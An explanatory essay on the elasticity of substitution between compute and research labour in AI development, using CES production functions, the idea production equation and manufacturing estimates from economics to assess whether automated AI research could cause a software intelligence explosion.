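# The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research, and what it implies for an intelligence explosion

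## Compute, labour and the elasticity of substitution

AI research depends mainly on the labour of researchers, which includes thinking, coding and judgement, and on the computing power they use to test their ideas. The elasticity of substitution between compute and labour measures how easily a developer can make up for less of one by using more of the other. Economists have long applied the same measure to workers and machines in factories. It has become important for AI because AI systems now do a growing part of the research, so the supply of research labour may soon grow much faster than the supply of chips.

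Suppose a laboratory suddenly had a million capable AI researchers but no more chips for experiments than before. Under the standard formula, AI could improve anywhere from hardly any faster to many thousands of times faster, depending mostly on the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

A million agents is a reasonable figure. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI how many agents based on today's most capable models could run on the chips that manufacturers will make in the next two years. Their answer was somewhere from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million running at once. Most of those chips will do other work, but even at the low end of that range, a million agents would need only about 3% of them.

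### What researchers do and what experiments cost

Cognitive labour, written L, is the thinking, coding and judgement that go into research, whether people or AI systems supply it. For example, a researcher at an AI company proposes a change to a model's architecture or training data, writes the code, decides how to test it and interprets the results. A good idea often lets the developer reach the same capability with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how much less compute is needed because of better software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

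Single steps can be far smaller than that. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind AI agent whose discoveries shortened language model training by 1%. Nobody can reliably identify a gain that small by reasoning alone. The obvious test is to train one model with the change and one without, which uses compute whether or not the idea works.

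The literature often blurs the different uses of compute. Training compute goes into the final training run of a released model. Experimental compute, written K, goes into testing research ideas; Whitfill and Wu call it research compute. Inference compute runs trained models, whether for paying customers or as AI systems that do research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that "compute" most commonly means training compute but sometimes means experimental compute. A shortage of training compute limits how large the next model can be, while a shortage of experimental compute limits how many ideas can be tested. For the elasticity, a compute bottleneck means a shortage of experimental compute, where more or better researchers add little because they lack the compute to run their experiments.

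Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% paid for the final runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released, so it is a little too broad as a measure of K. The gap between final runs and other work is probably narrower in calculations performed than in spending, because chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a final run.

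Some companies now spend more on this kind of compute than on staff. MiniMax, for example, spent $142 million on it and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Inference is an odd case because it uses compute to supply AI labour. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was split roughly equally between R&D and inference. OpenAI runs models for its own researchers as well as for customers. Cunningham and colleagues note that, in July 2026, OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference. A chip cannot run an AI researcher and an experiment at the same time, so a real laboratory with a million AI researchers would have to divide its chips between the two uses. The simplest models avoid this trade-off by assuming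 that some chips always do inference and others always run experiments. Better software then lets the inference chips run more AI researchers, so L grows while K stays constant.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Labour can certainly substitute for compute up to a point. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists ways in which abundant labour could save compute. Researchers with more time could test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate the results. They could also design more informative experiments, optimise all the software the experiments run on, think harder about which ideas to test, and stop each run as soon as its result is clear.

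Stopping failing experiments early lets researchers' judgement substitute for compute, but only up to a point. Suppose a laboratory plans 100 experiments that would each use the same amount of compute if run to completion, and half of them would fail. If researchers can recognise each failure a tenth of the way through, the whole set uses as much compute as 55 full runs. Recognising failures at the start would reduce this to 50. Better judgement can't reduce it further unless the laboratory can also make the successful runs use less compute.

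Forethought's imagined sceptic makes a similar argument about research as a whole. Machine learning is empirical, so it requires experiments. Clever researchers will find ways to use laboratories' compute more efficiently, but eventually the experiments will be about as efficient as they can be. Meanwhile, the easy discoveries are made first, and later ones need more testing. If K stayed constant, progress would then slow down however many AI researchers there were.

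Forethought replies that, in the extreme case, an unlimited number of AI researchers could simulate an experiment without running it by working through the neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Forethought acknowledges that this is absurd as a practical proposal, but it does show that replacing compute with labour is logically possible. It doesn't show how much labour that would take. If replacing each additional experiment takes a thousand times as much thought as replacing the one before, the possibility makes very little practical difference.

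The two sides agree that labour can save some compute, but disagree about whether it can keep doing so once labour has grown a thousandfold or a millionfold. Training time is a further obstacle, separate from this dispute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that training each new generation of models could take months, and a laboratory might face this delay even with plenty of chips.

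### The elasticity and the CES function

Economists express this disagreement as one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ). It is the percentage change in firms' ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If firms respond by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If they hardly change the mix, because each researcher needs a certain amount of compute and has no use for more, σ is close to 0. The inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. "Complements" is slightly misleading, since labour can still replace some compute at, say, σ = 0.5, although each further unit of compute takes rapidly more labour to replace.

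To get from this number to a prediction, most of the literature uses the CES function, a production formula whose name stands for "constant elasticity of substitution":

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

F is effective research effort, which combines compute and labour. K and L are the amounts of compute and labour relative to their starting amounts, so both equal 1 at the start. The compute weight, γ, is compute's share of research spending at the start. The substitution parameter, ρ, re-expresses σ to shorten the algebra. It is negative for complements and positive for substitutes. At σ = 1, where ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

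Notation varies between authors. Forethought uses ρ and writes α for the weight on compute; its ρ of −0.2 corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses σ for the elasticity of substitution between different research tasks, not between compute and labour.

The formula also predicts how a firm will spend its money, and this is what makes σ measurable at all. A firm that wants a given F at the lowest cost will adjust its budget until the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to F as the last dollar spent on labour. Write p_K and p_L for the prices of the two inputs. The extra effort from one more unit of compute is γ(F/K)^(1/σ), and from one more unit of labour it is (1 − γ)(F/L)^(1/σ). Setting the ratio of these equal to the ratio of the prices and rearranging gives

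K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) × p_L/p_K]^σ

Suppose a laboratory splits its research spending evenly, so that γ is one half, and the price of compute then halves relative to labour. The price ratio p_L/p_K rises from 1 to 2, and compute per unit of labour goes from 1 to 2^σ. Each unit of compute costs half as much as before relative to labour, so the laboratory now spends 2^σ/2 dollars on compute for every dollar it spends on labour.

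| σ | ρ | Compute per unit of labour | Compute's share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | −∞ | unchanged | 33% |
| 0.5 | −1 | up 41% | 41% |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | doubles | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | quadruples | 67% |

With σ at 0.5, the laboratory buys more compute, but not enough to offset the lower price, so compute's share of the budget falls from 50% to 41%. With σ at 2, it buys so much more that the share rises to 67%. Cobb-Douglas is the borderline case, where the lower price and the larger quantity cancel out exactly and the share stays the same. This suggests estimating σ from company accounts by tracking how the mix of spending changes as chips get cheaper relative to researchers. Whitfill and Wu did this for four AI companies and found that compute and labour were substitutes in one version of the model and complements in another.

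We can use the same formula to answer the question about the million AI researchers. With K still at 1 and γ at one half, doubling labour raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 46% if σ is 2. These cases would be hard to tell apart by watching a laboratory double its staff. But multiplying labour by a million multiplies research effort by 2, 1,000 and about 250,000 respectively. An error in σ that would matter little in a forecast for next year's hiring can therefore change the predicted research effort by orders of magnitude when AI systems take over the work.

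### Lasting acceleration and temporary spurts

Research effort, fast progress and an intelligence explosion are three different things. The idea of an explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would design better ones still. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe the feedback loop through AI software as the classic version. In this loop, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers find better algorithms.

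A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating in this way through better software alone, with physical compute constant. Forethought sets the bar at a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (physical training compute multiplied by A) in less than a year without more hardware. That is a very demanding standard, given that the 700-fold gain since GPT-2 took seven years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case where the growth rate of A rises as A rises, with no growth in inputs from outside the loop.

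An intelligence explosion requires each doubling of A to take less time than the one before. It would therefore not follow "unquestionably" once machines could design machines, as I. J. Good thought. Suppose the arrival of AI researchers immediately cuts the doubling time from a year to a month. If the next doublings take five weeks, then seven, then ten, the laboratory has had a large one-off gain and is slowing down again. If they take three weeks, then two, then one, progress is accelerating.

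Even real acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others, and they show how this can produce a temporary "growth spurt". If two processes each use half the compute of a training run, and AI researchers can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can never more than double, even if that process improves at an accelerating rate. Some algorithms also have limits of their own. For example, if the low-level code that runs on a chip already achieves 50% of the hardware's maximum performance, it can become at most twice as fast.

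A shortage of experimental compute can also end a spurt. Adding AI researchers speeds up the work while they are few relative to the available compute. But if σ is below 1, each doubling of their number adds a smaller percentage to research effort than the last, and that percentage shrinks towards zero.

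## How the elasticity enters the condition for explosive growth

The CES function relates a laboratory's research effort to its compute and labour. To predict whether progress would keep accelerating, economists also need to know how quickly that effort improves algorithms. To model this, most authors use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies.

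### The idea production equation

Whitfill and Wu write the equation as

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

The left-hand side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency improves. F is research effort, as given by the CES function, and θ is a constant that converts effort into progress. Most of the argument is about the two exponents, φ and λ.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a team that doubles A in a year can double it again the next year with the same effort. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find and the next doubling takes longer. At φ = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes the same team 41% longer than the one before. If φ is above 1, each doubling takes the same team less time than the one before.

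AI researchers have already used up some of the easy gains. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. A laboratory can make each improvement only once.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it helps less, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. At λ = 0.5, a laboratory needs four times the effort to double its speed. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls these diminishing returns the "stepping-on-toes effect" and the growing difficulty of finding ideas the "fishing-out effect".

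Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, θ A^(φ−1) F^λ. If φ is below 1, A^(φ−1) shrinks as A rises, so a laboratory must keep increasing its research effort, F, to maintain the same growth rate. The growth rate stays constant when A grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as F. This ratio is the returns to research, r. If research effort and A both double every year, r is 1.

A long period of steady growth reveals r but not λ and φ separately. For example, r is 1 if λ is 0.3 and φ is 0.7, or if λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.4. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys methods for estimating the equation and tries them on US productivity, computer chess and other software. It is often unclear what to count as research effort. Counting only programmers, for instance, misses the contribution of growing experimental compute. The paper reports that often no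 measure of research effort explained progress significantly better than assuming that effort had no effect. Research does have an effect, so this mostly shows how little we can learn about λ from the available data. The equation is a reasonable way to organise the argument, but nobody has confirmed it to the standard of a physical law.

### When AI systems supply the labour

Now suppose that somebody builds an AI system that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Whitfill and Wu write the total amount of research labour as

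L = H + A × K_inf / c

H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute available for research, and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher when A is 1. If the inference chips can run 1,000 AI researchers at the start, they can run 2,000 once A has doubled. The number of humans stays constant, so after enough doublings humans are a negligible share of the workforce and L grows in proportion to A.

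This is how the software feedback loop enters the equation. The equation measures K in physical computing power, so K doesn't rise with A, even though better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. The model also leaves out the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop in which higher economic output pays for more research.

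Once L depends on A, the whole right-hand side of the idea production equation depends on A. In the simplest cases it becomes

dA/dt = k A^m

where k is a constant and m combines all the ways in which a higher A affects further progress. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before. At m = 0.5 each doubling takes 41% longer. At m = 1 they all take the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At m = 1.5 each takes 29% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year at m = 1.5, the whole infinite series of doublings takes only 3.4 years, after which A is infinite. Explosive growth in this model therefore means that m is above 1.

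A real laboratory won't reach infinite efficiency, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks it will. The usual view is that the equation could hold for a while, perhaps over many orders of magnitude, until some limit stops the process.

Ord's more serious objection is that economists chose a power of A largely for convenience. If dA/dt were A × log(A) instead, A would grow faster than any exponential but would not reach infinity in finite time. Reaching infinity in finite time also requires the time for one trip round the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. If each new generation of AI researchers takes at least a month to build, at most twelve generations fit into a year, and A is still finite after that year however large each improvement is. So m > 1 is best read as a test of whether progress would keep accelerating while the equation remains roughly right.

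The condition also concerns efficiency more than intelligence. The explosive growth in the model is in the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, and Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a more accurate name. Whitfill and Wu point out that intelligence would also explode if it rises without limit as effective training compute increases, but that is an additional assumption.

### The three conditions

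The value of m depends on the elasticity of substitution, because σ determines how much a growing number of AI researchers adds to research effort when K is constant. Whitfill and Wu find that growth is explosive if

- φ > 1, when σ is below 1
- φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, when σ is exactly 1
- φ + λ > 1, when σ is above 1.

In the Cobb-Douglas case, σ = 1, research effort is K^γ × L^(1−γ). K is constant and L grows in proportion to A, so effort grows in proportion to A^(1−γ). Raising this to the power λ and multiplying by A^φ gives progress proportional to A^(φ + (1−γ)λ). Explosive growth requires this exponent, m, to be above 1. Fixed compute never completely blocks progress here, but it weakens the feedback, since doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles research effort.

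When σ is above 1, ρ is positive, so the labour term in the CES formula, (1 − γ)L^ρ, grows without limit while the compute term, γK^ρ, stays the same and eventually becomes negligible. F is then approximately the labour term raised to the power 1/ρ, which is (1 − γ)^(1/ρ) × L. Doubling A doubles L and therefore F, so progress becomes proportional to A^(φ+λ). The exponent no longer contains the compute weight because F depends almost entirely on labour.

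When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. For example, if ρ is −1, then L^ρ is 1/L, and a million AI researchers contribute one millionth to it. Only the compute term remains, and research effort approaches a ceiling:

F → [γK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = γ^(1/ρ) × K

This ceiling doesn't depend on A. However many AI researchers the laboratory adds, F^λ can't rise above a fixed level, so A^φ is the only remaining source of lasting acceleration. Explosive growth therefore requires φ to be above 1.

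This is a very demanding condition, because if it held, an explosion could happen without any AI researchers. A laboratory with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips has a constant F, so its progress is also proportional to A^φ. If φ were above 1, each doubling of A would take less time than the last until the equation broke down. AI researchers would only make the explosion arrive sooner.

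Whitfill and Wu find a φ above 1 "fairly implausible", and most of the literature rules it out by assumption. Jones's model assumes that ideas get harder to find, and Ord notes that with a constant workforce it doesn't even allow exponential growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same assumption. Some evidence from outside AI supports it. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier estimates that found weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas, which means φ is somewhat below 1. AI could be an exception, but anyone who expects φ above 1 needs to explain why good ideas would become easier to find after researchers have taken the obvious ones.

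### How high the ceiling is

The three conditions change abruptly at σ = 1. Suppose φ is 0.7, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5. With σ at exactly 1, m is 1.1 and growth is explosive. With σ at 0.99, growth eventually slows down. This small difference in σ matters little to a real laboratory, because the conditions describe what happens as A grows without limit. Whether the laboratory would ever notice the slowdown depends on the height of the ceiling.

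With γ at one half, unlimited labour can raise research effort at most 2-fold if σ is 0.5, 16-fold if σ is 0.8 and 512-fold if σ is 0.9. At σ = 0.99 the limit is about 6 × 10^29-fold, so something else would surely stop progress first. Knowing that compute and labour are complements is therefore not enough to predict a serious bottleneck.

The ceiling also depends on the compute weight, γ. If σ is about 0.71, the ceiling is 20 times the starting level when γ is 0.3, 5.7 times when γ is 0.5, and 2.4 times when γ is 0.7. A laboratory that relies more heavily on compute at the start therefore has less to gain from abundant labour.

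For a more realistic case than unlimited labour, suppose that research labour rises 1,000-fold while compute stays constant, with γ at one half. At a σ of about 0.71, ρ is −0.4, and 1,000^(−0.4) is about 0.063. The CES formula gives

F = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.063)^(−2.5) ≈ 4.9

so a thousand times as much labour produces about five times as much research effort. The table gives the same calculation for other elasticities, along with the effect of a 10-fold rise in labour and the ceiling.

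| σ | ρ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, the first 10-fold rise in labour brings research effort most of the way to its maximum, and the next 100-fold rise adds almost nothing. At σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2), research effort is only a third of its maximum even after a 1,000-fold rise. Forethought concludes that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labour has risen about 100,000-fold. This slightly overstates the similarity, since the table already shows a threefold gap in research effort at 1,000-fold. The gap is much larger at 100,000-fold, where effort is up 316-fold if ρ is 0 and about 20-fold if ρ is −0.2.

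Forethought treats these figures as the pace of software progress itself, which amounts to setting λ to 1. If some research effort is duplicated, λ is below 1 and progress speeds up less. With a λ of 0.5, a 32-fold rise in research effort makes progress 5.7 times as fast.

A laboratory with σ below 1 can still accelerate for a while before the ceiling matters. All three conditions follow from the effective value of m, which at any moment is φ plus λ times the output elasticity of labour (the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more labour). This output elasticity starts at 1 − γ, then falls towards zero if σ is below 1, stays the same if σ is 1, and rises towards 1 if σ is above 1.

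If AI systems already do practically all of the research in the earlier laboratory, where φ is 0.7, λ is 0.8 and γ is 0.5, m starts at 1.1 whatever the value of σ, so progress is accelerating. But if σ is 0.71, m drops below 1 once A and the number of AI researchers have risen about 3.6-fold, when A is growing only about 6% faster than at the start. If σ is 0.91, the acceleration lasts until they have risen about 165-fold, and A's growth rate peaks at 29% above its starting level. In both cases progress then slows, and eventually each doubling of A takes about 23% longer than the last, as it would for a fixed team of humans with the same φ.

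### An older result about capital

Economists worked out the importance of σ = 1 long before anyone applied it to AI. Solow (1956), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, studied an economy that produces output from capital and labour and adds a constant fraction s of its output to its capital. In the basic model, the labour force grows at a constant rate n and technology never improves. With a Cobb-Douglas production function (σ = 1), the economy always settles into balanced growth, where capital and output grow at the same rate as the labour force, so output per head stays constant.

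Solow then tried a production function with an elasticity of 2:

Y = (a√K + √L)²

Here Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as machines, and a is a constant. Even without any workers, this economy would produce a²K, so its capital always grows at a rate of at least s × a². If that rate is above n, capital accumulation alone keeps capital per worker and output per head rising for ever. Suppose a is 0.5 and the labour force grows by 1% a year. An economy that saves 20% of its output has capital growth of at least 5% a year, and output per head rises without limit. If it saves only 3%, s × a² is 0.75%, and output per head eventually levels off.

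In 1960 John Pitchford extended the analysis to the full range of elasticities, in an article that Dowrick, Pitchford and Turnovsky (2004) reprinted in *Economic Growth and Macroeconomic Dynamics*. When σ is above 1, output per unit of capital can never fall below γ^(1/ρ), however much capital the economy accumulates, so with enough saving, income grows permanently faster than the labour force. When σ is below 1, the same expression is an upper limit on output per unit of capital. If the labour force then grows too fast for capital to keep up, extra workers eventually add almost nothing and income can grow only as fast as capital, which corresponds to the compute bottleneck in AI research.

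In AI research, labour accumulates while compute stays constant, the reverse of Solow's model with a constant labour force, where capital accumulates. If φ is 0 and λ is 1, the idea production equation has the same form as Solow's equation for capital. An elasticity above 1 then produces steady exponential growth, but not explosive growth, because φ + λ is exactly 1. Explosive growth requires φ + λ to be greater than 1.

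### Why easy substitution is not enough

An elasticity above 1 removes the compute ceiling, but growth may still not be explosive, because ideas can become harder to find faster than the workforce grows. If φ is below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to r > 1, where r is the returns to research. The Cobb-Douglas condition becomes r > 1/(1 − γ), so r must be above 2 if γ is one half. With r at 1.5, growth would then be explosive if σ were above 1 but not if it were exactly 1. Growth is not explosive at any value of σ if r is below 1.

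The table below compares two laboratories after better software has raised both A and the number of AI researchers 1,000-fold. Compute is constant, γ is one half, and AI systems do almost all the research. Each figure is the growth rate of A as a multiple of its starting rate.

| σ | High returns: φ = 0.7, λ = 0.8, r = 2.7 | Low returns: φ = 0.5, λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
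| 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.30 |

With high returns, the outcome depends on the elasticity. At σ = 2 the laboratory's growth rate rises to 11 times its starting level, and at σ = 0.5 it falls by more than three quarters. With low returns, progress slows at every elasticity in the table. At σ = 2, research effort still rises to 266 times its starting level, but duplicated work reduces the benefit to a factor of 9. A given percentage improvement also becomes 32 times as hard to find, so A grows 0.3 times as fast as at the start. Even if labour were a perfect substitute for compute, the growth rate would fall to about 0.4 times its starting level.

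## Estimates borrowed from manufacturing

In early 2025 nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then writing for Epoch AI, borrowed an estimate for capital (machines and buildings) and labour in American factories. Estimates of that elasticity range from about 0.3 to well above 1, and much of the spread comes from differences in economists' methods.

### Epoch AI's argument

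Earlier work at Epoch AI had suggested that a software explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. In Epoch's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argued that this assumption was probably wrong, because researchers also need data from experiments. Of the kinds of software Epoch had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. That coincidence suggests that experiments matter, but Erdil and Barnett concede that it doesn't show how far labour could replace experiments.

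*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) puts the elasticity between capital and labour in US manufacturing at about 0.7. Erdil and Barnett used this estimate to conclude that, if AI research is similar, a software explosion would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

The post doesn't show the calculation. Forethought guessed that it was based on the ceiling on research effort, which is about five times the starting level at σ = 0.7 if γ is one half. But a ceiling on speed doesn't limit how far progress can go. A laboratory working five times as fast as today could still improve its algorithms a thousandfold, given enough time.

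The idea production equation offers a better reconstruction. If AI systems do nearly all the research, progress accelerates only while the output elasticity of labour is above 1/r, where r is the returns to research. With σ at 0.7, the compute weight γ at 0.5 and r at 3, acceleration ends once A has risen fivefold. For it to last until A has risen tenfold, r must be at least 3.7. The claim is therefore reasonable for those inputs, but it is sensitive to γ. If γ is 0.3, with r still at 3, acceleration lasts until A has risen 36-fold.

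Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that software libraries, coding assistants and laboratory equipment had already automated much of R&D without any dramatic acceleration by early 2025. This suggests that research tasks complement one another, though it is weak evidence about whether labour and experiments do. They described all this evidence as low-quality and accepted that σ might be 1 or more in AI research, but concluded that a software explosion is unlikely by default.

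Erdil took a similar view in Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, mostly because of bottlenecks in experimental compute and real-world data. On 27 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, in which Erdil, by then a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group (Patel, 2026). Erdil gives a 10–20% chance of a software explosion within three years, and Kokotajlo gives over 50%. The explosion Erdil has in mind is a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and might fit ten years of progress into six months. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

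### How factories respond to local wages

Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 combines two kinds of substitution. When wages rise, a factory can use more machinery per worker. Customers can also switch to goods from factories that already use a lot of machinery, because those factories' costs rise by less.

In a revised version of *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2020) estimate σ within factories by comparing US plants in the same industry but in different places. Their main source, a census taken every five years, covers more than 180,000 plants. They assume that capital costs the same everywhere, while wages differ between commuting zones (groups of counties whose residents often work in one another's towns). They then infer σ from how much plants' spending on capital relative to labour changes with local wages. If σ is 0.4, a plant in a zone with 10% higher wages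 should use about 4% more capital per unit of labour and spend about 6% less on capital per dollar spent on labour.

Wages might be high in some places because the factories there have better technology, which would distort the result. Oberfield and Raval repeat the analysis using only the wage differences that they can trace to outside causes. For example, people accept lower pay to live somewhere with a pleasant climate, and the weather probably has little to do with a factory's choice of technology. They also use nationwide growth in other industries, which raises wages more in towns where those industries are concentrated. These methods give plant-level elasticities between about 0.3 and 0.6. *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) found a similar range, 0.3 to 0.5, from the plain wage comparison.

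The second step adds the customers. In its simplest form the formula is

σ for the industry = (1 − χ) × σ for the plant + χ × ε

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to price differences between plants, and χ measures how much plants differ in their reliance on capital. If all plants use the same mix of capital and labour, χ is 0, and higher wages raise every plant's costs equally, so customers have no reason to switch. If some plants use only capital and the rest only labour, χ is 1, and all substitution happens through customers switching between plants.

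In 1987 the average plant-level elasticity was 0.43 and the average χ was 0.1. The full model replaces ε with a broader measure of how a plant's size responds to its costs, which averaged 2.9. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, which matches the average that Oberfield and Raval report for individual industries. Adding substitution between industries raises the elasticity for all manufacturing to 0.72.

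By 2007 that figure was 0.54. About half of the fall came from customers responding less to price differences between plants, which has no obvious relevance to AI research. The choice of year still makes a large difference to the implied ceiling on research effort. With γ at one half, the ceiling is 5.9 times the starting level at σ = 0.72 and 2.3 times at σ = 0.54.

The revised paper gives an overall range of 0.5 to 0.7, so Epoch's 0.7 is now at the top. Higher wages also cause some plants to close and others to open, and a comparison between places doesn't separate this from changes inside plants. When Oberfield and Raval allow for these openings and closures, their lower and upper bounds on the elasticity average 0.35 and 0.65.

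### An estimate above 1

*The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (Karabarbounis and Neiman, 2013) estimated σ from the price of capital instead of the price of labour. Since 1975, the price of investment goods such as machines and computers had fallen by 25% worldwide relative to consumer goods. Over roughly the same period, workers' share of corporate income had fallen by about 5 percentage points. If σ is above 1, capital takes a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper, so the fall in its price could have caused the fall in workers' share.

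Two worldwide trends can coincide by chance, so Karabarbounis and Neiman compared 59 countries, each with at least 15 years of data between 1975 and 2012. Labour's share fell more in countries where the prices of investment goods fell faster, and from this they estimated an elasticity of about 1.25.

The effect behind this estimate is small. Suppose labour receives 60% of corporate income in two countries, and investment prices then fall by 10% in one and stay constant in the other. If σ is 1.25, labour's share falls by about one percentage point in the first country, whereas if σ is exactly 1, it doesn't change. To tell these cases apart, economists need accurate national accounts and must separate the effect of investment prices from everything else that changed over several decades.

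Karabarbounis and Neiman's result also depends on which income they count. They preferred corporate data because, for the whole economy, statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed person's income is a wage and how much a return on capital. When they used labour's share of income in the whole economy instead, the relationship was no longer statistically significant, so they could not rule out an elasticity of 1. But their separate analysis of ten industries in 14 developed economies also gave estimates above 1.

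Karabarbounis and Neiman treated the trends as moves from one steady state to another. Glover and Short (2019) instead modelled the path an economy follows while it adjusts. Using Karabarbounis and Neiman's data on labour shares and investment prices, they found an elasticity near or below 1.

Oberfield and Raval explain the decline in labour's share very differently. In US manufacturing it fell from about 73% in 1970 to 55% in 2011. With σ below 1, the rising cost of labour relative to capital should have increased labour's share. They conclude that something else, such as automation or offshoring, must have reduced the demand for labour enough to outweigh this effect.

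### Why one history is not enough

Economists cannot settle this disagreement with national statistics alone. In *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that economists cannot recover σ from a single history of output, inputs and marginal products (the extra output from one more unit of each input) unless they know something about how technology changed.

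The reason is visible in the CES function once each input has its own efficiency, b_K for capital and b_L for labour. A firm that minimises its costs then chooses

log(K/L) = constant + σ × log(p_L/p_K) + (σ − 1) × log(b_K/b_L)

Economists can observe the input ratio K/L and the price ratio p_L/p_K, but not b_K/b_L, the efficiency of capital relative to labour. When this efficiency ratio changes, technical change is biased towards one input.

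Suppose that over 20 years labour doubles in price relative to capital, and firms respond by using 41% more capital per worker. If labour's efficiency relative to capital stayed constant, σ is 0.5. But σ could also be 2, if labour became 2.8 times as efficient relative to capital. The price change alone would then have quadrupled capital per worker, and the efficiency change reduced the increase to 41%. Output figures don't help, because for either value of σ the two efficiencies can follow a path that fits those figures too.

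One solution is to assume how technology changed over time. Among the studies of US data that Oberfield and Raval list, an early one that assumed no bias in technical change found an elasticity of 1, while later ones that allowed for bias found values between 0.5 and 0.9. The alternative is to find price changes unrelated to changes in technology, which the climate comparison is meant to do.

The same problem arises in studying an AI laboratory's accounts. If the laboratory buys more compute per researcher as chips get cheaper, it may be substituting compute for labour. It may also have discovered methods that make large experiments more useful, in which case it would have bought more compute even at the old price.

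### What 121 studies found

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates of the capital-labour elasticity from 121 studies. They argue that the average estimate, 0.9, is much too high. A value that close to 1 would make the Cobb-Douglas function a reasonable approximation.

Part of the problem is publication bias. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.3, and researchers publish only estimates at least twice as large as their standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty. They can publish a correct estimate of 0.3 if its standard error is 0.1, but if the standard error is 0.5, they publish only estimates of at least 1. The published average is then too high, and the least precise studies report the largest elasticities. Without this selection, an estimate's size should be unrelated to its precision. Gechert and colleagues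 found that the two were related, and correcting for this reduced the average elasticity from 0.9 to 0.5.

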